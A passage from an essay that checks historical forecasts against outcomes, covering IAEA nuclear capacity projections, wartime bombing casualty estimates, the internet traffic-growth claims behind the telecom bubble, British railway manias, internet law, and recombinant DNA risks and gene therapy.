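| IAEA, 1974 | 3,600 most likely, 5,300 at most | 10–15 |
| IAEA, 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 3–5 |

In its 1974 forecast, the IAEA expected growth in nuclear capacity to slow, but it greatly underestimated by how much. World capacity grew by about 29% a year from 1965 to 1975. Reaching the forecast 3,600 GW required only about 16% a year afterwards, but actual growth was about 5.5%.

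### Demand, cost, regulation and opposition

Electricity use in industrial countries had been growing by 7–8% a year, and forecasters expected this to continue until the end of the century. Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues report in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* (1989) that growth fell to about 3% after the oil crisis of the early 1970s. Over 25 years, use grows 5.4-fold at 7% a year but only 2.1-fold at 3%, so utilities needed about a quarter of the new capacity that 7% growth would have required. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, several American models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated total energy demand in 2000 because they extended trends from years of cheap oil.

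Slower growth in electricity demand explains only part of the error in nuclear forecasts. The IAEA's 1974 forecast implied a total electric capacity of about 9,000 GW in 2000, 40% of it nuclear. By 1980 the agency had cut the total by more than a third and the nuclear share to 20–27%. Lower expected demand therefore accounted for slightly less than half of the cut in forecast nuclear capacity, and the smaller nuclear share accounted for the rest.

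That smaller share is puzzling, because the quadrupling of oil prices should have made nuclear power more attractive. Goodman and Krymm calculated that fuel savings would repay a nuclear plant's extra construction cost within three or four years. But utilities had to borrow the money first, when inflation and interest rates were at their peak. Reactor orders fell from 52 in 1974 to nine in 1978.

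Krymm and Charpentier concluded that economics could not explain this collapse and blamed "human and political factors", but their own article gives reasons to doubt this. They reported sharp rises in construction costs, which they attributed largely to stricter environmental standards, and acknowledged that the comparison with coal was less clear than that with imported oil. Even a plant that is cheap to run is a poor investment if demand stops growing. Both men also worked for an agency that promotes nuclear power.

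Cost, regulation and public opposition are hard to separate as causes of the decline in reactor orders. New rules can require design changes, and opponents can delay a licence, which adds interest to the cost of a half-built plant. Semenov and colleagues thought that public concern had hurt nuclear power more than slower demand had, but gave no estimate of either effect. The decline began more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so accidents can't have started it. That accident and the one at Chernobyl in 1986 may have prolonged it.

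National policy clearly made a difference. In 1988 France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power and the United States 19.5%, although both faced the same rise in oil prices. Goodman and Krymm had named France and Japan among the countries likely to meet the conditions for rapid growth. They were right about at least France, but their world total was off by a factor of ten.

### What a careful forecaster could have known

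A careful British planner in 1939 could have found most of the faults in the casualty multiplier. The Air Staff's data gave rates from 16 to 121 casualties per ton, depending on the raids chosen, and the fuller Barcelona figures had already arrived. The planner could not have known when Germany would attack or with how many aircraft.

More research on bombs would have helped, but the government had been unwilling to pay for it. Even with such research, forecasts based on physical reasoning could seem more accurate than they were. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data to forecast the damage and casualties that 500 bombers would cause in Coventry, but they overlooked homelessness. A government publication later said that the great raid on the city had "exactly confirmed" their forecast. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped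 half the bombs assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb did about twice as much harm as predicted.

Forecasters of nuclear power knew about many obstacles. Goodman and Krymm discussed financing, licensing, construction delays and public attitudes, and warned that nobody could yet quantify several of them. They also noted that existing estimates of how demand responds to prices covered only small price changes. Their main forecast was still 3,600 GW. A careful forecaster could at least have calculated a case in which electricity demand grew half as fast.

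By 1980, comparing the forecasts with reactor orders would have been enough to cast doubt on them. The IAEA's low case required an average of about 31 GW of new nuclear capacity a year until 2000 outside the Soviet bloc alone. Utilities had ordered 13.6 GW in 1977 and fewer reactors in 1978. Plants already on order could have made up the shortfall only for some years.

### Would wider ranges have been enough?

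If the Air Staff had admitted all the uncertainty in their 1937 figures, they would have forecast between 144,000 and 5.1 million casualties over 60 days, based on 16 to 121 casualties per ton of bombs and 150 to 700 tons a day. Britain had about 108,000 casualties in the whole of 1940, fewer than the low end of that range. The range would also have been too wide to be much help in deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, and planners could not have foreseen homelessness from any estimate of casualties.

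Titmuss argues in the planners' defense that they had a duty to consider the worst. That was a good reason to prepare for 600,000 deaths, but not to expect them. He also writes that people sometimes came to accept "statements of possibility" as "statements of fact".

The nuclear forecasters published ranges, but their low and high cases both assumed rapid growth. A range centred on 3,600 GW would have had to allow for an error of more than a factor of ten to include the actual figure of 351 GW. Allowing for the same factor in both directions would have given a range of about 350 GW to 37,000 GW, which is useless for planning uranium supplies. A separate case in which orders collapsed would have been more informative, because planners would have known what to watch for.

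The IAEA still publishes low and high cases for nuclear capacity. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA annual projections for nuclear increase* reports that capacity stayed within the agency's earlier ranges over the decade to 2022, but this is a weak test because capacity changes slowly. Modern Power Systems' *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections* reports that capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2024 and that the 2025 edition's cases for 2050 were 561 and 992 GW. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* reports that the 2026 edition raised the low case by 14%, to about 640 GW, and the high case by 5%, to about 1,040 GW.

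The high case is now about 1.6 times the low one, the same ratio as in the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 range. World capacity grew by only 7% between 2000 and 2024, but even in the low case it grows by 70% between 2024 and 2050. That may happen, since many governments now want more nuclear power, but if capacity grows as slowly as it did over the last quarter-century, it will end up below the low case.

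## What did earlier networks correctly predict about the internet?

By the 1990s, forecasters could compare the internet with railways, the telegraph, the telephone and broadcasting, all of which had long records. Those records were a useful guide to the risk that investors would lose money and a fair guide to what people would want from a network, though not to when they would get it. They were a poor guide to how fast traffic would grow. Some prominent forecasters also repeated political hopes that the telegraph had already failed to fulfil.

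### Two thousandfold or eightfold

Around 1990, American phone companies and most of their suppliers expected traffic to keep growing about as fast as phone calls, at roughly 10% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, report that these companies saw no need for a technique that sends several colours of light down one optical fibre, though it soon became a large industry. Past growth supported the companies' forecast. American phone calls grew by 5.6% a year over the twentieth century, the same rate as the mail since 1800. But traffic on the internet's main American backbone was already doubling every year, from 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) a month in December 1990 to 16 in December 1994. It then reached about 1,500 by December 1996, as the web reached the public.

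Within a few years most people in the industry believed the opposite. In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. The Associated Press opened its story on the report with that figure.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory pieced together the data they could find and concluded that traffic had gone back to doubling about once a year. The table shows what each rate implies over three years, starting from 3,250 terabytes a month, the midpoint of their estimate for December 1997.

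| Growth rate | Growth over three years | Implied US traffic in December 2000, terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, like phone calls | 1.3-fold | 4,300 |
| Doubling every year | 8-fold | 26,000 |
| Doubling every four months | 512-fold | 1.7 million |
| Doubling every 100 days | About 2,000-fold | 6.4 million |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic | About 8-fold | 20,000–35,000 |

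The 100-day rate gives a figure more than 200 times too high. At that rate, each of the roughly 150 million Americans online would have been receiving about 130,000 bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

The claim was partly true. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, first published in October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko (1999) traced the government's figure to a report whose data stopped at the end of 1996. Traffic had grown about 92-fold in the previous two years, doubling roughly every 110 days. The mistake was to assume this short burst would continue, much as British officials had based their forecast of bomb damage on one unusually destructive year. UUNET's executives had also usually meant the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet,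 as Odlyzko (2010) explained in an email to network engineers.

Traffic growth returned to its old rate after the web's arrival, but from a much higher level, so extending the longer trend would have underestimated traffic. A forecaster who had projected annual doubling from December 1994 would have expected about 1,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000, and the actual figure was at least 19 times higher.

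Earlier data networks offered a precedent for a burst of rapid growth that later slows. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to over 150,000. At that rate, there would have been 200 billion by the end of 2000. Around 1970, forecasters instead expected growth of 25–30% a year, and data traffic seems to have grown at about that rate until well into the 1990s.

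Coffman and Odlyzko also predicted in 1998 that data would overtake voice on American long-distance networks around 2002. At the end of 2000 the internet carried roughly half of the phone network's 53,000 terabytes a month. Odlyzko estimated that internet traffic had reached 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2001. The forecast was therefore about right, although the same researchers supplied most of the evidence. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, complained that there had been no real data since 1995. It estimated that traffic doubled every 12 to 18 months in the later 1990s, or grew four- to eightfold in three years.

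They were less accurate about the next decade, for which they expected traffic to keep doubling each year. *Internet Traffic Growth* still found traffic close to doubling annually, but by 2008 Odlyzko's own measurements showed that growth had fallen to roughly 50–60% a year. In early 2001, some analysts had more accurately projected a fall to about 50% by 2005.

### From a false rate to unused fibre

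If demand had been growing twelvefold a year, almost any amount of new fibre would soon have filled up. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that Crowe offered this as proof that American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. Coffman and Odlyzko think the belief in explosive growth was perhaps the biggest cause of the boom in optical networks. Nobody can measure how much it contributed, because new carriers and equipment makers were also racing one another to build.

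In 2002, NYU's Stern business school put the cost of laying 90 million miles of fibre at $30 billion. At the time, most of that fibre was still unused and several of the companies that built it were bankrupt. Odlyzko gives a figure of about $100 billion for American long-distance fibre networks.

Investors could have tested the claim at the time. In an interview in early 1998, John Sidgmore, who ran the internet business of WorldCom, UUNET's parent company, said that each year its internet revenue was doubling and the capacity of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Both could be true only if prices had fallen by about 80% or customers were leaving much more of the network idle, but UUNET had not cut its prices.

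Another popular belief, that users would immediately fill any new capacity, was not always true. In May 1998 Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that use had been "brisk", but its daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third.

Odlyzko asked network operators what they had believed during the boom and summarised their replies in *off-topic* (2010). Engineers at large networks had been fairly sure by the late 1990s that the 100-day claim was false. Those at small companies were more likely to take it seriously, and one recalled a thousandfold increase in two years at his own business. The doubters rarely spoke in public, partly because some did not want to criticise colleagues in front of outsiders, and partly because the claim helped engineers get money for new equipment. Managers at AT&T's internet service were telling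 customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed them in late 2000 that the true figure was about twofold, many seemed disappointed, even though their own service was growing fourfold and therefore gaining market share.

Traffic growth did not slow when telecom shares crashed in 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko found that it stayed steady from 1997 to 2000, and concluded that investors had discovered that the growth they were counting on had never existed. In *The New Economy*, DeLong and Summers similarly do not attribute the wider fall in technology shares to slower progress in computing.

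### Three railway manias

Railways are the usual comparison for the telecom crash. Britain had three railway manias, and investors did not lose in all of them.

The railway mania of the 1830s eventually paid off. Promoters had promised dividends of 10–15%, and critics reasonably objected that these hopes rested on one or two successful lines. According to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010), established railways were paying 4.3% on the money invested by early 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847, when government bonds had recently yielded about 3%. But the boom would have looked like a failure in January 1840, when a group of leading railways, excluding three large lines that were already running, had cost shareholders £18.0 million and was worth £14.9 million on the stock market.

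In the 1840s investors did far worse. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that they were implicitly counting on railway revenues of £60 million a year by about 1850, up from £6 million in 1845. Revenues in 1852 were £15 million. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, describes a third boom, which added about as much track as the second and also ruined many people.

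The losses of the 1840s came partly from a historical analogy. Investors had just seen an earlier railway boom succeed despite similar warnings, and in 1845 one observer called its companies "triumphant successes". Revenues had grown about tenfold during that earlier expansion, so another tenfold rise did not sound absurd. But the industry had been tiny the first time. By 1845 its revenues were already over 1% of national income, and a tenfold rise would have taken them above 10%, in a slowly growing economy. Odlyzko found that even Charles Mackay, who had written a famous history of popular delusions in 1841, cheered the railway boom on.

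Some economists reject the idea that railway investors were deluded, because dividends, growth and risk can explain much of the movement in share prices. Even if they are right, the £60 million figure was four times too high.

A forecaster in 1999 could have counted two bad outcomes in three British manias, which was good reason to take the risk of heavy losses seriously. But three cases are too few to give a reliable probability, and they could not show when a crash would come. The more useful lesson was to work out how much revenue the new network needed and who would pay it. Hardly anyone did this in the 1840s, and the same calculation would have shown that the telecom boom was unsound. Odlyzko published his detailed comparison of the two booms a decade after the telecom crash, so it is an explanation of the losses rather than a forecast.

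Before building a railway line, British promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate demand by counting the goods and passengers already using nearby roads and canals. Their estimates were very accurate in the 1830s but failed badly in the 1840s, so the method's good track record was a poor guide to its later accuracy. One weakness was that it did not allow for competition between railways, which mattered much more once there were many of them.

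The railway manias also suggested that the infrastructure would stay useful, because the enthusiasts were right about eventual demand. Investors in the 1840s imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain had about 24,000 miles at the peak in the early 1920s. In 1845 William Aytoun published a satire about a railway through a desolate Scottish valley. Readers identified the valley with Strathfillan, which had two railways by 1894. Eventual demand does not show that the lines investors paid for were well placed. Contemporaries and later observers thought the early network inefficient, although Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced something worse.

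The same thing happened with the internet, and much sooner. Woolley (2011), in *Telecom investors*, reports that Americans were spending 22% less on telecoms, after inflation, than in 2000 and getting far more for it, while the industry's investors had had a terrible decade. However, the roughly €100 billion that European phone companies spent on licences for third-generation mobile spectrum built nothing, because it bought only permission to use the airwaves. The railway comparison applies to durable things that later customers can use, such as tunnels and buried cable.

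### Collapse, shopping and the fax machine

People who write about failed internet forecasts usually quote Robert Metcalfe, Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions gives a broader picture, with more than 4,000 statements from 1990 to 1995, including many forgotten ones. The archive is searchable, but it isn't a sample scored for accuracy, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

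Another way to avoid picking favourites is to take every dated forecast in one document. The opening chapter of the Commerce Department's report contains four:

- One billion people might be online by 2005, which was about right.
- Personal computers would handle 100,000 million instructions per second by 2012, which the fastest ordinary desktop chips did.
- Several hundred satellites would bring fast connections to the whole planet by 2002. No such service existed until around 2020.
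- Businesses might trade more than $300 billion a year with one another over the internet by 2002. This is hard to grade, because official figures mixed internet orders with orders over older private networks.

The two clear successes were about quantities that were already growing steadily, and the clear failure was about a system that nobody had built.

The same chapter compared the internet with broadcasting and concluded that people were adopting the internet faster than any earlier technology. According to the chapter, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people and television took 13, but the internet took only four. The report counted radio's years from its invention and the internet's from its opening to the general public. The internet took nearly 30 years if we count from 1969, when its ancestor, the ARPANET, made its first connections.

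Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for linking computers, predicted in an InfoWorld column in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of an audience. But he was writing in the middle of the 92-fold surge, and he was right that the network was under strain. Some of the engineers who replied to Odlyzko recalled that equipment makers and local phone companies could not keep up, and that the shortage helped slow traffic in 1997. In August 1996 the online service AOL went down for 19 hours. Metcalfe underestimated how much an older network could help the internet. Coffman and Odlyzko think the internet survived the surge because it could use the phone industry's existing infrastructure, and they doubted that it could do so again once it had outgrown the phone network.

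Stoll, an astronomer and early internet user, dismissed online shopping in Newsweek in February 1995. He wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, that there was no trustworthy way to send money, and that the network lacked salespeople. His doubts looked reasonable for a few years, and online sales were still under 1% of American retail sales in 1998. But Amazon's sales had risen from under $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997, and the U.S. Department of Commerce said in a follow-up report that online commerce had outgrown almost everyone's expectations. By the mid-2020s, online sales made up about 16% of American retail sales.

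Stoll could have corrected his forecast about online shopping by looking at an older network, the mail. Sears had used it since the late nineteenth century to sell goods to people who never met a salesperson. That comparison suggests that remote shopping would work for many goods once customers could pay safely, and that shops would survive, since mail order never replaced them. Both predictions were correct, but the comparison could not have shown how large a share of sales would move online.

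In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman compared the internet with a more recent network, the fax machine. He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He did not specify how to measure that effect, and economists still argue about how much computing and electrification raised productivity and how long the gains took, but he was wrong by any plausible measure. A fax machine sends copies of documents, and a forecaster who knows that can guess most of what it will ever do. The comparison left out the internet's most important feature, its open standards, which let outsiders add new services without asking the network's owners and so made its value in 1998 a much weaker guide to its later value.

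Forecasters also greatly underestimated older kinds of network. In the early 1980s, McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but there were about 97 million by the middle of that year.

### Talking, watching and paying

The telephone's history was a good guide to what people would want from the internet. Ordinary conversation was the reason nearly every household came to want a phone, though many people had at first dismissed it as "idle chatter" and thought the telegraph was good enough for business. Email made up about three-quarters of ARPANET traffic by 1973, a year or two after it was introduced, although the designers had built the network for sharing computers and had not listed email among its purposes. The way people used the mail and the telephone gave grounds to expect email's popularity.

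Because voice calls had succeeded, the phone industry assumed that people would like calls with pictures even more, and it launched video telephones several times between the 1960s and the 1990s. Customers were uninterested and sometimes hostile. Network planners also drew on broadcasting and expected video to fill future data networks. In the early 1990s, cable and phone companies lost large sums on promises of "500 channels".

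Planners who reasoned from television and the telephone correctly predicted that people would use networks for video and video calls, but they expected this decades too early. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko treated these predictions as failures. They forecast that real-time streaming would shrink as a share of traffic, perhaps within a decade, because people would copy films and music to large hard disks and machines would exchange data that no human ever saw. Their main forecast was wrong, as video now makes up more than half of all internet traffic and video calls are routine. They were right about a technical detail, since streaming services now send video as a series of small files that arrive shortly before they are watched.

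Broadcasting was also a good guide to how online services would pay for themselves, since radio and television had relied on advertising for decades. But many people doubted that online advertising would ever bring in much money until Google went public in 2004. Before building the company on advertising, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had argued in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards the advertisers. Google's success shows that any such bias did not drive users away, but it does not show that the founders were wrong to worry about it.

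### Newspaper, broadcaster or phone company?

The legal rules for the internet depended on which older medium lawyers compared it to. In American law, printers could publish almost anything. Broadcasters needed licences and faced limits on indecent material. Phone companies were common carriers, which had to carry everyone's messages on equal terms and were not responsible for their content. In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool warned that publishing might lose the freedom of print and fall under the tighter rules for electronic media as it moved onto electronic networks.

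In 1996 Congress did roughly what Pool had feared when it passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to display "patently offensive" material online where children could see it. The government defended the law partly by citing a 1978 ruling about a radio broadcast. The Supreme Court struck down the provisions on offensive material in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). It said broadcasters had weaker protection because of a long history of regulation, a shortage of frequencies, and the way programmes enter the home uninvited. None of these applied online, so the broadcasting comparison failed. This reasoning is close to Hesse's second condition, that the new case must not lack anything essential to the old outcome. The Court instead likened people who put up web pages to pamphleteers.

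In the same case, the Court repeated a forecast that the number of internet users would rise from 40 million to 200 million by 1999, which was about right and if anything a little low. The government had argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet. The Court replied that the internet's rapid growth contradicted this, and it was right, since the growth continued. In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted that technology might eventually make it practical to keep children out of parts of the internet, as the law keeps them out of certain shops, and that laws requiring this could then be valid. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

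Comparisons worked less well for companies that host other people's words. In 1991 a federal court likened the online service CompuServe to a library and held that it was not liable for a libel it did not know about. In 1995 a New York court likened CompuServe's rival Prodigy to a newspaper, because Prodigy removed some messages, and held that it could be liable. The two rulings implied that a company could reduce its risk by not moderating. Congress disliked that result and in 1996 gave both kinds of service broad immunity, so nobody found out where the newspaper comparison would have led.

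The common-carrier comparison is even less settled. US regulators placed broadband companies under common-carrier rules in 2015, repealed the rules in 2017 and tried to restore them in 2024, and a federal appeals court blocked the attempt in January 2025. Both sides forecast serious harm if they lost, but the rules changed too often to test either forecast fairly. The technology writer George Gilder made the bolder claim that broadband monopolies would be "inevitable, virtuous, and fleeting". An article in The American Prospect responded with the example of Western Union, which gained a telegraph monopoly in 1866. That monopoly eventually became obsolete, but it lasted for decades, as AT&T's hold on the telephone did later, so "fleeting" was optimistic.

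### Peace and democracy

When the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858, the American writers Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that "old prejudices and hostilities" could not survive now that nations could exchange thoughts so easily. The cable failed within weeks. By 1870 the United States had fought a civil war in which commanders directed armies by telegraph, and France had declared war on Prussia after Otto von Bismarck published an edited telegram to provoke the French.

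In 1997 Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the MIT Media Lab, made much the same prediction about the internet, saying future children would not know what nationalism was. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall. China went on to build the world's most extensive system of online censorship, and nationalism is still common among people who grew up online.

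These forecasters did not use the record of earlier networks. The telegraph, the telephone and radio had all spread without ending wars between the countries they connected, and governments had used each of them for command, surveillance or propaganda. A network makes it easier for citizens to organise and for the state to watch them. The record gave good reason to doubt that the internet would bring peace, but it was much less help in predicting which governments a network would weaken. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used social media in the uprisings that toppled their rulers in 2011, and a forecaster who knew only the history of the telegraph could not have explained why those governments fell and China's did not.

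## How well did forecasts about genetic engineering hold up?

Forecasters overestimated both the early dangers of genetic engineering and the speed of its medical benefits. In the 1970s many biologists feared that moving genes between species might create new diseases, but nobody has documented an outbreak caused by the experiments they worried about. In 1999 a leading geneticist expected genetic tests to guide everyday medicine by 2010, which did not happen. But the cost of reading DNA fell much faster than its earlier trend. Unlike people forecasting wars or networks, biologists could test some of their fears in a laboratory.

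### The fear of a new germ

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the pieces with enzymes, some of which leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher can join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the gene too.

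In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, recalls in Pollack and Cobb (2022), *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, that he feared the experiment might cause cancer in people. He telephoned Berg, who postponed the experiment.

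By 1973 a new enzyme had made recombinant DNA work much easier. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), scientists universally observed the moratorium.

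About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), written by the conference's organisers, set out these rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed, from lab coats up to airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

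With almost no data, people at the time relied on three comparisons.

The first analogy was with germs that escape from laboratories. Researchers had died of infections they caught at work, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had dedicated a building to some of those who died. But the laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not cause disease, and the question was whether an added gene could make it do so. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes two other classes of cases that forecasters could have used. Laboratory mutants are usually feeble, which suggests that an engineered microbe would soon die out, while species introduced to a new continent sometimes spread and cause great disruption. Nobody had a good way to choose which class to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

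There was better evidence on cancer viruses, because SV40 had accidentally contaminated some early polio vaccine. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that by January 1973 the available data on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. Scientists who met that month also found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. These findings were somewhat reassuring about SV40, although cancers can take decades to appear and nobody had tested a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes. They were much less reassuring about viruses in general, and later research showed that hepatitis B and some papillomaviruses do cause human cancers.

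The atomic bomb was the least useful of the three comparisons. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", and Time's *Doomsday* compared the moratorium with the physicists' 1939 attempt to keep atomic data from Germany. The bomb showed why scientists might want to stop and think before an irreversible step, but it gave no evidence about whether an altered bacterium would survive, spread or make anyone ill. The physicists had also measured the neutrons that made a chain reaction plausible by early 1939, while the biologists had no comparable result.

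### The polyoma tests

The organisers of Asilomar admitted that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or their viruses could infect an animal, and they asked for experiments to find out. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led the best-known tests. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. If bacteria could pass on a working virus, polyoma in mice was a good place to see it happen. The experiment had three main steps:

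1. Join the virus's complete DNA to a plasmid and put it into a weakened strain of *E. coli*.
2. Feed the live bacteria to some mice and inject them into others.
3. Test the mice later for antibodies to polyoma, which would show that the virus had infected them.

The researchers also tested the purified DNA and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) carrying polyoma DNA, and published their results in 1979. Bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid infected none of the mice. Some phages and purified DNA with two copies joined end to end did infect mice when injected, but far less effectively than polyoma itself. Two copies probably caused infection because a mouse cell can recover one complete copy from them, whereas a single copy is interrupted where it joins the plasmid.

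Rowe and Martin recreated the feared sequence of events and checked whether the mice became infected. This was much better evidence than any of the analogies, because they did not have to decide whether an engineered bacterium was more like an escaped germ or a feeble mutant. But they tested only one type of danger, and the result did not show what would happen if gut bacteria made a toxin or a hormone.

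Other evidence covered some of those cases. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it generally died out within days. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 agreed that adding DNA could not make that strain capable of causing an epidemic. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, shortly before Rowe and Martin published, so the polyoma results supported the change but can't have been the only reason for it.

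### Were the fears wrong, or did the precautions work?

Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health. If a million independent experiments with the same risk cause no disaster, we can be 95% confident that the risk per experiment was below about three in a million. This calculation overstates the evidence of safety, since most of the experiments were routine and many took place under containment.

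If containment had been preventing disasters, some should have appeared after the NIH relaxed the rules. None did, even though most experiments were unregulated by 1995 and some had become school exercises. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so the early precautions offered less protection than people thought. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. This evidence and the direct tests make it much more likely that the fears about ordinary experiments were wrong than that the precautions averted a disaster.

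The same can't be said of the most dangerous experiments, which the rules prohibited or kept under strict containment. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a single mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. A harmless gut bacterium and a virus that already causes disease belong in different reference classes.

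The worried scientists are harder to judge as forecasters because they gave no probabilities. Grace points out that many of them may have thought a disaster unlikely but still worth guarding against. If a scientist put the chance at 5%, for example, the absence of a disaster hardly counts against that estimate. The summary statement also acknowledged that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect", which was correct.

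Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of disasters. He is right about whether the scientists acted sensibly on what they knew, but their forecasts can only be checked against what happened.

### Insulin and gene therapy

Some of the earliest forecasts of benefits were accurate, although forecasts of benefits, like warnings of danger, rarely included dates. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed in 1969 using bacteria to make useful products such as human hormones. The company Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US regulators approved it for sale in 1982.

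Critics doubted that genetically engineered insulin was needed. A submission printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) argued that pig insulin was adequate for most patients and that collecting more pig pancreases would be safer than risking insulin-making *E. coli* in people's guts. Most patients could indeed use pig insulin, but manufacturers largely replaced it with the engineered version, and the bacteria never appeared in people's guts as feared.

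Insulin was relatively easy to forecast because doctors had prescribed it since the 1920s and already knew that it worked, what dose to give and who would buy it. Only the manufacturing was new. Other products were harder to forecast. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that scientists at the time of the conference expected important drugs, industrial products and better crops soon, but that these took longer than predicted and some never came.

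Gene therapy treats disease by changing or adding genes in a patient's cells. It required several unproven steps: getting the gene into enough of the right cells, keeping it working and avoiding harm to the patient. The table compares two dated forecasts about gene therapy with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A RAND panel in 1964 gave a median date of 2000 for the feasibility of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | In 2000 French doctors reported the first clear success, in infants born without a working immune system |
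| In 1995 W. French Anderson, who had led the first approved gene therapy trial, expected doctors to use it regularly for many illnesses within 20 years | By the end of 2015 Europe had approved one gene therapy for an inherited disease, and the United States none |

The RAND panel's date was remarkably accurate, though one success among many forecasts may be luck. The panel predicted feasibility, while Anderson predicted widespread use, which came much later. Evidence against rapid progress was available at the time. In December 1995, a panel commissioned by the NIH concluded that no trial had definitively shown a benefit and that researchers had oversold their results.

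In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled his liver disorder with diet and drugs, volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors gave him a corrective gene carried by a modified cold virus. He died four days later after a severe immune reaction. Regulators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers.

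The French success was also more dangerous than it first seemed. Five of the 20 boys in that trial and a similar British one developed leukaemia, because the virus that delivered the gene had inserted it near genes that can drive cancer. One of the five died. Biologists in the 1970s had worried about viral DNA causing cancer, but mainly through escaped bacteria rather than medical treatment.

Researchers developed safer viruses for delivering genes, and approvals became more frequent. US regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, one for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in 2019 and a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy that they and their colleagues had designed for his mutation in about six months. The same year, two teenagers died of liver failure after receiving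 an approved gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Gene therapy now works for some rare diseases, but thirty years after Anderson's forecast it is still not a routine treatment for most patients.

### Crops and resistant weeds

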